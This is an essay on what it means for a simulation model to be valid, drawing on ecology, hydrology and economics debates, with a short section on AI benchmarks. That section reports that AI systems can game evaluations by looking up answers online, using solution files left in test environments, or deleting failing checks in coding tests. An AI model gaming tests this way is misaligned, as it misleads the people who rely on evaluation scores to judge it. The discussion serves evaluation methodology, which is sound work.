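# What it means for a simulation model to be valid, and what follows for AI evaluations

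## What a simulation model is and how modellers test one

A simulation model is a computer program that represents a real system and updates its state over time, step by step, under stated rules. Ecologists use such programs to project forests and fish populations, and engineers use them to plan factories. *Simulation Modeling* (Hartig 2017), a guide to the ecological literature, distinguishes them from older mathematical models because they apply rules that directly give the next state instead of solving equations with calculus. They can therefore handle systems that consist of many distinct individuals, depend partly on chance, or are too complicated for calculus. People rely on these programs when they set fishing quotas and spray forests, so they want to know when they can trust a model. Modellers call this the question of validity, and ecologists have argued about it since the 1960s.

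### A fish stock in one equation

Fisheries offer a convenient example. NOAA (2025), the US agency for the oceans and the atmosphere, describes stock assessment models as mathematical representations of fish stocks. Its scientists use them to estimate how many fish there were in past years and how heavily boats fished them, and to project where the population is heading. One of the simplest is the Schaefer model, which treats the whole stock as a single weight of fish, its biomass. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Stock Assessment Model Descriptions*, models of this type need the total catch over time and an index of the stock's abundance, such as a research survey can supply. As a yearly rule, the Schaefer model reads:

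B(t+1) = B(t) + r · B(t) · (1 − B(t)/K) − C(t)

Here B(t) is the biomass at the start of year t and C(t) is the catch during that year. The number r sets how fast a small stock grows, and K is the largest biomass the water can support. As the stock approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth slows.

Suppose that K is 100,000 tonnes, r is 0.4 and the stock stands at 50,000 tonnes. Growth over the year is 0.4 × 50,000 × 0.5, or 10,000 tonnes. If boats take 8,000 tonnes, next year's stock is 52,000. The program then repeats the calculation from 52,000 and, with the same catch, gets 53,984 for the year after. Growth in this model never exceeds 10,000 tonnes a year, so a steady catch above that figure eventually reduces the stock to zero, which a manager would want to know before setting a quota.

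The fish in the sea are the target system, the real thing that the model represents. The biomass is the model's state, and the equation is its rule for calculating the next state. The numbers r and K are parameters, which stay fixed during a run, while the yearly catches are inputs, which come from outside the model. The output is the series of biomass figures that the program prints.

The dispute over validity depends on the difference between that output and the model's structure, meaning the parts, processes and cause-effect relations that the modeller has built in. The Schaefer model has a simple structure, with one undivided stock, growth that slows with crowding, and losses to fishing. Suppose surveys show a stock falling for ten years, and two teams model the decline. One team attributes it to fishing and keeps r constant. The other lets r fall as the water warms, because fewer young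 fish survive. With suitable parameter values, both models could produce nearly the same falling line despite their different structures. The difference would matter if someone used them to find out whether a lower quota would bring the fish back. The stock would recover in the first model but might recover very little in the second.

### The vocabulary of testing

In ordinary English, "verify" and "validate" mean much the same thing, which has caused a lot of trouble. In *Testing ecological models*, Rykiel (1996) gave each word a narrow technical meaning and defined three other terms. Many ecologists still start from this paper.

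Verification means checking that the program correctly carries out the model its makers had in mind. Some errors are mechanical, such as a plus sign where the catch should have a minus. Errors of logic are harder to find, because they may surface only in circumstances that nobody anticipated. For example, a Schaefer program can run for years on a healthy stock before anyone notices that a quota of 8,000 tonnes takes a stock of 5,000 tonnes down to minus 1,100. For this reason modellers generally verify a large program only for the circumstances in which they expect to use it. Verification also doesn't test the science behind the model, so a program can carry out the Schaefer rule perfectly even if real fish do not grow that way.

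Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output agrees with a set of data. Modellers can rarely measure r or K directly, so they try different values and keep those that best reproduce the surveys. NOAA Fisheries' *Fish Stock Assessment 101* (2012), an introduction for the public, describes scientists calibrating their models on catches, surveys and fish biology, and presents the closeness of the fit as the sign of how reliable the estimates and forecasts are. But Holling, Bazykin and colleagues (1978) warned in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* that a modeller can tune practically any complex model to practically any historical record, and that the causes inside the tuned model need not resemble those in the world. A good fit to the data used to set the parameters is therefore weak evidence for the model, so modellers often hold back part of the record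 for testing.

Rykiel uses "validation" to mean a demonstration that a model is accurate enough for its intended use within its intended range of situations. The model either passes or fails criteria that somebody has to state. The result holds only under the conditions of the test, which include all the modeller's unwritten assumptions about the real system.

A model is credible when its user believes in its validity enough to justify basing research or decisions on it. How much belief is enough depends on how much people know about the system and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be, and Rykiel holds that nobody can put an absolute number on credibility. Some modellers have tried, by grading each aspect of a model and adding up the grades. Sargent (1996), in *Verifying and Validating Simulation Models*, a tutorial from the engineering side of the field, advised against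 this because the total looks objective although the grades are matters of opinion, and because a model can pass with a defect that still needs correcting.

Qualification means testing a validated model on new cases to find its limits. Each pass widens the range of situations in which people may use the model. A failure restricts it to the cases it has already passed, where it remains as useful as before. Holling's group did something close to this with a model of the spruce budworm, a moth whose caterpillars strip fir and spruce trees. They had built it for the Canadian province of New Brunswick, where outbreaks came every 30 to 45 years. In northwestern Ontario, outbreaks are more intense and tend to come 60 or more years apart. When the team entered Ontario's smaller share of susceptible trees and its weather, which suits the budworm better, the model produced the Ontario pattern.

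### The modelling cycle

Rykiel fits these activities into a diagram that he adapted from Sargent, whose own account has three parts. The first is the problem entity, the system or situation that somebody wants to understand. The modeller analyses it to produce the second, a conceptual model, which is a description in words, logic or mathematics. For the fish stock, this is the Schaefer equation and the reasons for choosing it. The modeller then turns the conceptual model into a program, which is the third part, the computerized model, and experiments with it to draw conclusions about the problem entity. Modellers usually repeat this cycle several times before they have a version that satisfies them.

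Verification sits on the step from the conceptual model to the program. Sargent's other checks concern the concept, the output and the data.

Conceptual validity requires a model's theories and assumptions to be correct, and its structure and causal relations to be reasonable for the intended purpose. Modellers test some assumptions statistically. For the rest, they mostly rely on people who know the system to read the equations or a flowchart and judge whether they make sense. Rykiel relaxes the standard by letting modellers leave out processes that certainly operate, or even include a relation known to be false, if they can justify it. The Schaefer model needs this allowance because it combines birth, growth and natural death into one term and ignores the age of the fish, although young fish do not breed. A biologist might accept these simplifications when setting a rough quota but not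 when studying how fishing changes the age of a population.

Operational validity concerns only whether a model's output is accurate enough for its purpose across the range of situations the model is for. Most testing checks this kind of validity. Modellers plot simulated and observed figures on one graph, run statistical comparisons, or ask experts whether they can tell the model's output from real records. In Rykiel's view, the strongest test is a forecast made before anyone has collected the data.

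Such comparisons can go wrong in two ways. Sargent calls the chance of rejecting a valid model the "model builder's risk" and the chance of accepting an invalid one the "model user's risk", and he considers it extremely important to keep the user's risk small. The amount of data affects both risks. An inaccurate model will probably pass a test that uses only a few observations, while a great many observations may cause even an accurate model to fail over differences too small to matter.

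A model can pass one of these checks and fail the other. Rykiel writes that a model based on sound science can still make inaccurate predictions, and that accurate predictions can come from a model whose mechanisms differ from those of the real system.

Data validity means that the data used to build and test the model are adequate and correct. Rykiel describes the model and the data as two moving targets that modellers try to lay one over the other. Catch records, for example, miss fish that crews throw back or fail to report, and a survey net samples a tiny part of the sea. Sargent observed that attempts at validation often fail because it is hard to get enough accurate data. He added that modellers can do little to guarantee correct data beyond collecting them carefully, checking them for consistency and looking into odd values.

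The budworm project ran into a problem of this kind. In its model, the volume of wood in the forest declined even without insect damage. Everybody in the field had assumed that the volume was high and would stay high if managers controlled the insects, so Holling and colleagues spent two months searching the model for the mistake. When they finally looked at the raw data on forest volume, which had been available all along, the data agreed with the model. By their own account, they should have spent two days looking at those data instead. Rykiel describes the case as one of misinterpreted data. People were wrong about what the measurements showed, and testing the model against that belief would have led them to reject a model that was right.

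### Two answers

Asked whether a model is valid, some modellers answer that it is if its output is accurate enough for its stated purpose, whatever the mechanism inside. Others answer that it is valid only if its structure matches the target system in the respects that matter to the question. (A third group holds that nobody can validate a model of a natural system at all, because that would mean proving it true.)

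Rykiel's paper is the standard statement of the first answer. Hartig thinks ecologists have since become bolder and now often use simulations to test or compare hypotheses about nature, which implicitly assumes that the models are structurally realistic. The two teams with the shrinking fish stock show why the two answers can lead to different judgements of a model. Either team's model might do for estimating next year's biomass under the same quota, but a close match to the data is not enough to decide whether boats or warm water caused the decline.

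### Tests of AI systems

A similar question arises about artificial intelligence, but there the test itself needs validating. An AI model is a trained system, such as the one behind a chatbot, and need not simulate anything. An AI evaluation gives an AI system tasks and scores the results to support a claim about the system. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems, though some writers call the set of tasks itself an evaluation. People also take the tasks and the score to represent some wider ability. This step causes the difficulty, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in the field, includes it in its definition of a benchmark.

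A score can be high for other reasons. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), a survey of testing methods, points out that questions from openly shared benchmarks can end up in the material developers use to train the next system. The score is then like the fit of a fish model to the surveys that set its parameters. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists shortcuts that systems can take, such as searching for the answers online and finding solution files left in the test environment. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and the real tasks on which they are reliable. A test has what researchers call construct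 validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. A programming test lacks it if a system can pass by deleting the checks that its code failed.

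## The argument that models of natural systems cannot be validated

The best-known case against validation came out of work on groundwater and nuclear waste. The US government was studying Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as a place to bury radioactive material, and regulators needed to know whether they could trust models of such sites. The Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that nobody can determine this for any model of a natural system. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), the philosopher Wendy Parker counted more than 1,800 citations of their paper.

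Oreskes and her co-authors use "verify" in its dictionary sense, to prove something true, whereas Rykiel reserves "verification" for checking a program. They give "validate" the weaker meaning of establishing that something is legitimate, as a contract is valid if nothing has nullified it. They object that modellers and government agencies use both words as if they meant proof that the model matches reality.

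### Open systems

The argument starts from a distinction between closed and open systems. Arithmetic is closed because people fix the meaning of every symbol and nothing outside can interfere, so a proof is conclusive. Claims about the world concern open systems, where outside events can interfere. Suppose a writer promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains tomorrow. It rains, but a visitor finds the house empty because the writer's mother has died. The promise was honest but incomplete. If p entails q, no outside event can change that, so Oreskes and colleagues are not quite right to present it as a law of logic that "p entails q" holds only in a closed system. The example shows that people dealing with an open system seldom know everything that belongs in p.

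Groundwater models are open in several ways. A modeller needs to know how easily water passes through the rock at every point, but has measurements from only some places. Those measurements usually cover a much smaller volume than the blocks the model divides the ground into, which can be kilometres across, and it is uncertain how the two scales relate. More drilling would not solve this, because closely spaced boreholes could change the flow, and complete knowledge would require mining out the whole region. The data also contain assumptions. Geochemists often assume that minerals have reached equilibrium with the water around them, because they lack data on reaction rates, although many rocks show signs of disequilibrium.

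Adding detail to an open model does not close it. *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, a later essay by Oreskes, describes a "complexity paradox": each process that a modeller adds for realism brings new quantities to measure, so the model gets harder to test even though it may become more realistic.

To derive a prediction from a theory or model, scientists have to add assumptions about everything else the prediction depends on, which philosophers call auxiliary hypotheses. When the prediction fails, they may not be able to tell whether the theory or one of these assumptions is wrong. For example, Copernicus's claim that the earth goes round the sun implied that the stars should seem to shift position over the year. Astronomers looked, saw no shift, and many rejected the theory. But the mistake was in two auxiliary hypotheses, that the stars were fairly near and that the instruments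 were good enough to detect the shift.

### Why a match proves so little

A successful prediction is harder still to interpret because, as with the two models of the shrinking fish stock, different structures can produce the same output. Scientists call this nonuniqueness, and philosophers call it underdetermination. Before geologists accepted plate tectonics, for example, they considered drifting continents and vanished land bridges equally good explanations for the related animals on both sides of the South Atlantic. When two models fit the data equally well, Oreskes and colleagues see no way to choose between them except by simplicity, elegance or personal and political preference. More data can break the tie, but in their view there may always be another model that fits all the data too.

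Errors can also cancel out unnoticed. In 1965 hydrologists used an electrical analogue, a circuit standing in for the aquifer, to forecast how far groundwater levels in Nebraska's Blue River basin would fall by 1982. According to the US Geological Survey report *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources*, the forecast and measured declines were somewhat similar in size. But Alley and Emery (1986), in *Groundwater model of the Blue River basin, Nebraska*, found that the forecast had assumed too little pumping and had still overestimated the declines. They thought the model's storage coefficient, the share of an aquifer's volume that yields water as the level falls, was probably too low.

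Such errors can offset each other. Suppose farmers remove 10 million cubic metres of water from beneath 100 square kilometres and the coefficient is 0.1. The water level falls by one metre. If the true figures are 20 million and 0.2, the level also falls by one metre, so a modeller who used half the true value for both would still predict the fall correctly. In Nebraska, putting the actual amount pumped into the old model would have made its forecast much worse.

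The argument's remaining step is that a modeller cannot conclude that a model is right because the wells show the levels it predicted. Doing so commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Suppose a writer will stay home and work on a paper if it rains. A visitor who finds the writer at home with the paper cannot conclude that it is raining, because the writer may have decided to work through a fine day. A modeller learns more from a mismatch, which shows that something in the model or its inputs is wrong, even if nobody can say what.

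### Forced empirical adequacy

Calibration makes a match even easier to achieve. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that science should aim at empirical adequacy, meaning theories that agree with what people can observe, whether or not they are true about what people can't observe. Oreskes and colleagues accept that a calibrated model can be empirically adequate, but they call this adequacy "forced".

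They had in mind a procedure from hydrology textbooks. The modeller calibrates the model on the first part of the record of observations, tests it on the second and, if the match is good, declares it "verified". According to the textbooks themselves, the test usually goes badly, and the modeller then adjusts the parameters again. This turns the second part of the record into more calibration data, and the model has failed the only test it faced. Oreskes later compared this with the work of astronomers who followed Ptolemy in putting the earth at the centre. Their system could not fail because they kept adding circles to the planets' paths until it fitted the observations.

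This charge does not apply to a modeller who never tunes the model to the second part of the record and who accepts the result of the test. Hydrologists have designed strict versions of such a test. *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* (Andréassian, 2023), which reviews the dispute thirty years on, describes a scheme that the hydrologist Vít Klemeš published in 1986. Its harder levels require a modeller to calibrate on wet years and test on dry ones, or to use the same parameters in a neighbouring river basin. Klemeš later told Andréassian that he had always expected modellers to avoid these tests, because they knew their models would not pass.

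Even when a model fairly passes a test against historical records, the test only shows that it matched the past. An error in the inputs may be too small to detect in a few decades of records but grow large over the centuries that matter for a waste site. Conditions may also change.

### What they allow

Oreskes and colleagues argue that nobody can demonstrate that a model of a particular site is accurate, even if it is. Observations can confirm a model by degrees, and the more numerous and varied the successful tests, the more probable it is that the ideas behind the model are sound. This confirmation is always partial, and it shows how a model performs relative to the data, other models of the same site and expectations based on experience elsewhere. Oreskes and colleagues recommend words such as "excellent", "good", "fair" and "poor", which prompt people to ask what the model is good for.

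"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" allows that a general-purpose program, such as the widely used groundwater program MODFLOW, might be called "valid" if it has no detectable flaws and no internal contradictions. Once somebody enters the numbers for a particular valley, the results depend on those numbers and on the auxiliary hypotheses, so the word no longer necessarily applies. Some hydrologists used "verification" for checking a program against an exact mathematical solution, but the paper prefers "bench-marking". In surveying, a benchmark is an accepted reference point whose absolute value nobody can know.

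On this account, models are mainly aids to inquiry. A model can strengthen a hypothesis that already has other support or expose discrepancies in another model. Researchers can also change one assumption at a time to find out which measurements they most need. Oreskes and her co-authors think models are most useful for challenging accepted ideas, and they advise scientists to be suspicious when asked to validate a predetermined result. They remark that they had never seen a paper in which researchers wrote that the data invalidated their model.

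### Old forecasts checked against events

The logical argument would apply even if every model forecast came true. Post-audits, in which researchers compare old forecasts with what happened, provide evidence that forecasts are often wrong.

In *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, Konikow (1986) checked a forecast of groundwater levels in two river basins in central Arizona. Anderson, a hydrologist, had calibrated a model on data from 1923 to 1964 and used it to forecast changes in those levels over the next ten years. Konikow compared the forecast with records from 77 wells and found a poor correlation. The model had overstated the decline by an average of 73 feet (22 metres), and the errors had a standard deviation of 47 feet (14 metres). Correcting the forecast for the average error would therefore still have left large errors at many wells.

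Konikow traced the average error to the forecast's assumption about total pumping, which was badly wrong. That assumption was an input, so one could argue that the model itself was not at fault. But the errors in water level did not follow the errors in pumping from place to place, so he suspected the model's structure as well. The model treated a three-dimensional aquifer as two-dimensional and ignored subsidence, the sinking of the land. Hanson later audited models for Avra Valley, also in Arizona, and estimated in *Postaudit of head and transmissivity estimates and ground-water flow models* (1996) that leaving out subsidence could make forecasts to 2025 wrong by more than 40 feet.

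Another audit examined a model of salt in the groundwater along 18 kilometres of the Arkansas River valley in Colorado. The modellers had only one year of data for calibration, and their forecast of salinity trends from 1971 to 1982 did not match measurements at the end of that period. According to *Recalibration and predictive reliability of a solute-transport model* (1986), fixing the model involved adding a process it had left out, the movement of salt through the ground above the water table.

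Oreskes and colleagues cite a 1992 review of five post-audits in which none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Typically, they say, either the modellers had misconceived the system or it had changed in a way they had not foreseen. The sample was small and not random, and "accurately" is not given a threshold. Oreskes later cited a wider group of audits, including studies of economic forecasts, and reported that the vast majority of predictions had failed, many by more than their stated margins of error. She also noted that few models had ever been audited.

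Her essay also contains the best counterexamples. Astronomers predict eclipses to the minute, and meteorologists forecast the next few days well. The atmosphere is as open a system as any aquifer, so openness alone does not rule out good forecasts. She attributes the astronomers' success to the fact that eclipses depend on a few quantities that hardly change. Weather forecasters succeed, in her account, because they issue millions of forecasts a year and learn from their mistakes almost at once. A groundwater modeller, by contrast, may wait decades for a single result. Even so, these successes do not prove the models true, since Ptolemy's astronomy made better predictions than Copernicus's for many decades.

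### The campaign against a word

Konikow had called the post-audit "a valuable method of verifying a model", but six years later he no longer wanted to use the word "verifying". In *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992) used the cases of an aquifer in South Dakota, salt beds in New Mexico and a valley in California to argue that calibration gives no unique answer and that validation is "a futile objective". In their editorial *Ground-water models*, Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993) explained that caveats would not help because the public has its own understanding of "valid".

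The USGS, which employed the pair, agreed with them and told staff in *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993) to adopt their terms, such as "history matching" and "model evaluation". It conceded that the change of wording would not alter how much confidence a model deserved. Oreskes made the same concession in *Evaluation (not validation) of quantitative models* (1998) but still argued for "evaluation", because calling a model validated does not make it valid. The National Research Council's *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) judged the case against validation persuasive and used her term.

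Careful wording may offer little protection. In 1997 the US National Weather Service issued two flood outlooks for Grand Forks, North Dakota, of 47.5 and 49 feet. The town prepared for 51 feet, the river rose to 54.11, and the flood caused between one and two billion dollars in damage. Oreskes uses the case to warn against confident forecasts, but the forecasters had attached disclaimers, and local officials still treated the numbers as facts.

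### Replies from modellers

The French hydrogeologist Ghislain de Marsily and two colleagues answered Konikow and Bredehoeft in 1992. As Andréassian recounts, they thought it pointless to doubt the foundations of a groundwater model, which are the conservation of mass and Darcy's law, an observed rule that flow is proportional to the difference in water pressure that drives it. They argued that the uncertain parts are the parameters and the geometry of the rock, and that testing a model on new data increases confidence in those. Konikow and Bredehoeft replied that "valid" still misled the public, but they agreed that post-audits were useful. Oreskes and colleagues called the French position commendably honest, and predicted that the public would react very differently to "engineering confidence" than to "verified". By then the two sides disagreed more about the word "valid" than about what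 a test can show.

Two other hydrologists, Refsgaard and Knudsen, reversed the American usage. In a 1996 paper that Andréassian quotes, they say that modellers can validate a model of a specific site by showing that its errors stay within acceptable limits outside the calibration period, but that nobody can ever validate a general modelling system. Oreskes and her co-authors would apply the word to the general program but not to the model of a site. The two positions are compatible because Refsgaard and Knudsen use "valid" to mean accurate within limits, while Oreskes and her co-authors use it to mean free of detectable flaws.

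Rykiel objects that people who call validation impossible have equated it with certainty, when it should mean a degree of belief. This objection fits the paper's opening sentence, which declares both verification and validation impossible, better than it fits the body. The body says that validation need not mean establishing truth, then criticizes agencies whose definitions implied that it did.

Rykiel also objects that "confirm", the word Oreskes and her co-authors prefer, is no better. Dictionaries list "confirm", "validate" and "verify" as synonyms, so "confirmed" sounds no more provisional than the others. Oreskes and her co-authors had already noticed that dictionaries define these words in terms of one another, and concluded that scientists need to use them consistently. They use "confirm" in a technical sense from philosophy, in which confirmation comes in degrees. Rykiel can hardly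 object to that, since he gives "validation" a technical sense of his own. He does have a point that ecologists would struggle to replace every term the public misreads, and he would rather educate the audience.

Parker accepts that nobody can prove a model true, but objects to the alternative offered by Oreskes and her co-authors, who treat a model as a complex hypothesis that evidence can support. Modellers usually know from the start that this hypothesis is false, because they have simplified some processes and idealised others, so it makes little sense to collect evidence for it. It can also do harm, since a user who hears that good results have "confirmed the model" may trust its other results, including some that the simplifications distort. The Arizona model, for example, simplified the aquifer to two dimensions, which could go unnoticed while the model matched past data. Parker wants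 researchers to test narrower claims, such as whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Openness, underdetermination and the fallacy of affirming the consequent affect every general claim about the world. Oreskes and colleagues accept this, and write that nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis. So these problems give no reason to trust a groundwater model less than the theory behind eclipse forecasts.

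The reasons for distrust come from the empirical part of the paper's case: how many parameters a modeller can adjust, how soon a forecast can be checked, how often the situation recurs and how accurate earlier forecasts were. By these standards, the Department of Energy's forecasts of radioactive releases at Yucca Mountain ten thousand years ahead do very badly, and tomorrow's weather forecast does well. These are all matters of degree, so they justify strong distrust of some models, but not the claim in the paper's first line that validation is "impossible".

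In her 1998 paper Oreskes argued that nobody can show that a model of a complex natural system will predict reliably before people use it. This claim depends less on proof of truth. Her example was lead in the environment. Scientists do not fully understand how the body processes lead, and they cannot measure how much a particular child swallows. They also use measurements from one moment to represent years of exposure, and they assume that conditions will stay the same. Rykiel's answer to the last difficulty is that modellers must validate a model again if its context changes. This works for a factory, where the manager can see that the machines are different, but someone forecasting the next fifty years of an aquifer cannot check beforehand whether the context will stay the same.

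### Where Oreskes and Rykiel part

Hartig's guide to the literature says that Oreskes and her co-authors share Rykiel's view, and describes their approach as pragmatic, meaning that a model is valid if it performs as desired. This is a misreading, though the two papers have much in common. Both deny that accurate output shows a model's mechanism to be right, and Rykiel cites the earlier paper on this point. He also follows its advice in recommending that modellers specify a model's context and give general audiences measures of performance instead of simple declarations of validity.

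Oreskes and colleagues reject the idea that meeting a performance criterion makes a model valid. The hydrogeologist C. F. Tsang had proposed that when uncertain data make a criterion impossible to meet, modellers should change it to one that is more plausible but still acceptable. Oreskes and colleagues ask who decides what is plausible and acceptable. Scientists assessing Yucca Mountain had called a model adequate if it served to show compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues argue that this left open whether the regulations were adequate.

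The same scientists thought it wasteful to test a model in areas that had no bearing on compliance. Rykiel's scheme can allow for this, since failing a test outside a model's intended range only marks the limit of that range. Oreskes and her co-authors want the extra tests, because success in varied conditions supports the ideas built into the model and failure may cast doubt on them. They also disagree with his pass-or-fail verdicts. They see the either-or choice as the central problem with the language of validation, because most models agree with some of the data and not with the rest.

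## Validity as meeting stated performance criteria

Rykiel gives a model a pass-or-fail verdict, even though it may get some things right and others wrong, because he asks only whether it meets its specification. Before anyone tests the model, its makers must state what it is for, how well it has to perform and in what context people will use it. A model that meets this specification is acceptable for use, even if a better one exists.

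Goodall, whose 1972 paper Rykiel summarises, thought people should ask how good an ecosystem model's predictions are, instead of accepting or rejecting the model. He expected any complex model to predict some quantities well and others badly. Rykiel handles such mixed results by ranking the criteria, so a fishery model might pass because it predicts biomass well enough, even if it gets the average age of the fish wrong. The two approaches are easy to combine. A manager can measure the errors, as Goodall suggests, but still has to decide whether to use the model, and it helps to have settled beforehand how large an error is too large.

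Ecologists seldom state the performance criteria a model must meet. According to Rykiel, they usually print simulated and observed figures together and invite the reader to agree that the model did a reasonable job. It is hard to see how a model could fail that test. In 1977, Mankin and colleagues called an ecosystem model valid only if everything it did corresponded to something a real ecosystem does. No model could meet that standard, so they proposed judging models by their usefulness instead, which is close to what Rykiel means by validity.

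People who model factories and organisations tied validity to purpose much earlier. Jay Forrester wrote in 1961 that validity "divorced from purpose, has no useful meaning" (quoted by Pala, Vennix and Kleijnen in *Validation in Soft OR, Hard OR and System Dynamics*). But Forrester's school, system dynamics, also insists that a model produce "the right behavior for the right reason". So one can agree with Rykiel that validity depends on purpose and still demand a correct mechanism if the purpose needs one.

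Context is what modellers most often forget to specify. Rykiel's example is a model of the vegetation on the volcano Mount Saint Helens. Such a model might leave out eruptions and assume that plants grow and compete on undisturbed slopes, and ecologists could validate it for those conditions. After an eruption, plants have to colonise bare ground. The earlier validation doesn't cover that, so anyone who wants to use the model there has to test it again. Rykiel admits that modellers can't write down every assumption of this kind, and he lets them omit those that any ecologist would know.

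### Why theory is different

Rykiel holds that modellers can validate a model's output and its data but not its theory. They can check output against a stated margin of error and data against a stated standard of quality. They can't validate theory this way, because a match between output and observations doesn't establish that the proposed mechanism is right, and later evidence may always count against it. A failed test doesn't refute the whole theory either, since the fault may lie in a single assumption or in something the modeller left out.

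This is in tension with conceptual validity, which does apply to a model's theories and assumptions. The two are compatible only because Rykiel accepts a good justification for the theory without requiring anyone to show that it is correct.

The distinction goes back to a 1976 chapter by the ecologist Hal Caswell, who, in Rykiel's summary, separated models built to predict from models built to understand. Modellers validate or invalidate a predictive model by testing whether it performs, much as engineers test a machine. A theoretical model is a scientific hypothesis, so evidence can refute it or corroborate it. A corroborated model has survived attempts to prove it wrong. The same model can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Suppose the team that blamed fishing for the shrinking fish stock, and kept the growth rate constant, has a model that forecasts next year's biomass within the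 required margin. It passes as a predictive model, but a study showing that fewer young fish survive in warmer water would refute its explanation of the decline.

Caswell later wrote that nobody ever validates empirical data either. Rykiel disagrees, but only in the sense that data can meet a quality standard.

### Fifteen hits in twenty years

Since no objective standard exists, Rykiel thinks ecologists should agree on a convention. They have already done this with the 0.05 level for statistical significance, which is also arbitrary. He proposes, as a start, that a model's output for the most important variables should fall within the 95% confidence interval 75% of the time. He doesn't say how to construct the interval, but presumably each observation has its own.

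Suppose observers count the breeding pairs on a seabird island every year for 20 years. They can't see every nest, so each count comes with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true number 95 times in 100. A model passes if its figure falls inside that year's interval in at least three quarters of the years, or 15 of the 20. A model that does so in only 14 years fails, even if it missed a fifteenth interval by a single pair.

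The convention carries very little risk of rejecting a good model, which Sargent calls the "model builder's risk". A model that gave the true number of pairs every year would miss about one interval in 20. To fail, it would have to miss at least six in 20 years, and the chance of that is about 3 in 10,000 if the misses in different years are independent. The model user faces a larger risk, that of accepting a poor model. A model that hits only 60% of intervals in the long run still has about a one in eight chance of scoring 15 or more in 20 years. With so few counts, many results near the pass mark depend on luck. A model whose long-run rate is exactly 75% will fail about 38% of the time.

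Now suppose the colony hardly changes. The counts average 500 pairs, each interval extends 40 pairs on either side of the count, and in 17 of the 20 years the count lies between 460 and 540. A flat line at 500 falls inside the interval in those 17 years and passes comfortably. It includes no births, deaths, food or weather, and it would still be at 500 the year after an oil spill killed half the birds. Holding back data wouldn't help much, because an average of the first ten years would probably pass on the last ten as well.

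Less careful fieldwork would make the test easier to pass. If it widened the intervals to 100 pairs on either side, even a line at 450 would pass, because it would fall inside the interval in the same 17 years.

Rykiel could accept all of this. The flat line may be good enough for predicting next year's count on a quiet island. In Caswell's terms, it is a validated predictive model but not a candidate theory of seabird colonies. Still, the example shows that a pass may mean little when readers don't know what other models would have passed.

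### Friedman's stronger claim

The economist Milton Friedman went further than Rykiel in a 1953 essay. Critics had complained that economic theory describes business owners as working out exactly which decisions will bring them the most profit, which real owners don't do. Friedman replied that a theory should be judged by whether it correctly predicts the class of events economists want it to explain, not by whether it describes business owners realistically.

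The philosopher Marcos Picchio discusses two of Friedman's examples in *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered*. One theory predicts where leaves grow on a tree by supposing that each leaf calculates how to get the most sunlight. The other predicts an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that the player solves the equations of motion. Leaves can't calculate and few players know the equations, but Friedman considered both theories acceptable as long as their predictions were right. Rykiel holds that good output doesn't prove a theory, whereas on the usual reading of Friedman, the output is the only thing about a theory that needs checking.

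That reading may be unfair to him. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, finds the essay so inconsistent that readers can construct several different positions from it, and he offers a realist reading. Still, the usual reading is the one that has influenced economists.

Simon (1963), in *Problems of Methodology*, doubted that economists had made the successful predictions on which the defence relied. Nobody had observed whether firms maximize their profits, and an outside observer would be no better than the firms at finding the point where profits are greatest. There was also a good deal of evidence that owners can't do the necessary calculations. Simon accepted unrealistic assumptions where the world comes close enough to them, as it sometimes does to a perfect vacuum. He added that economists' statistical tests show whether a deviation is likely to be due to chance,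 when the more important question is whether it is too large to tolerate. Rykiel's stated criteria are an attempt to answer that question.

Daniel Hausman's *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992) is a stronger objection because it grants Friedman that prediction is all economists want. Someone buying a used car wants it to drive safely, cheaply and comfortably, but a test drive isn't the only useful evidence of whether it will. The drive samples a small part of what the car will do, and a mechanic who opens the hood may find a component that is about to fail. If the buyer could test the car's whole future, there would be no reason to look. Similarly, people need a theory most where they don't yet know the outcome, and its assumptions are evidence about how well it will predict there. Hausman concedes that some false assumptions are harmless, like a broken air conditioner in Alaska, and that inspection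 matters less for a car that has run for years without trouble. It matters most when the owner plans to use the car in new conditions.

Picchio illustrates the objection with Friedman's own later work. In the 1960s many economists relied on the Phillips curve, a statistical relationship in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. It had fitted the data well, and policymakers thought they could use it to reduce unemployment by increasing the money supply. In an address published in 1968, Friedman argued that this would work only for a while. When the extra money raises wages, workers at first think they are better off and supply more labour. Then they notice that prices have risen too and demand higher wages, and unemployment returns to its old level with inflation higher than before. In the recession of 1973 to 1975, inflation and unemployment rose together, as Friedman's argument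 had implied they could.

So Friedman found the fault by asking what individual workers believe, which is the kind of inquiry his essay had apparently ruled out. Picchio acknowledges that historians dispute parts of this story. A defender of the essay could also point out that a prediction eventually settled the matter, but that evidence came after governments had to choose a policy in the 1960s, when the curve's record was good.

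Rykiel's account handles the Phillips curve better than Friedman's does. Observing inflation and unemployment is a different context from changing one to influence the other, so the curve would have needed a new test before anyone used it for policy. But a change of context can be hard to notice. While a volcanic eruption is obvious, nobody could tell that workers' expectations were part of the curve's context without some idea of why the curve held. To apply Rykiel's rule, modellers therefore need some knowledge of the mechanism, even when they care only about output.

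### Who sets the criterion?

Whoever sets the criterion largely decides whether a model passes. If the convention for the seabirds required 70% of the intervals, the model with 14 hits would pass, but if it required 80%, even the model with 15 would fail. A team that wants its model approved has an interest in the lower figure, and Rykiel leaves room for this by saying that criteria may evolve along with the model, especially in research.

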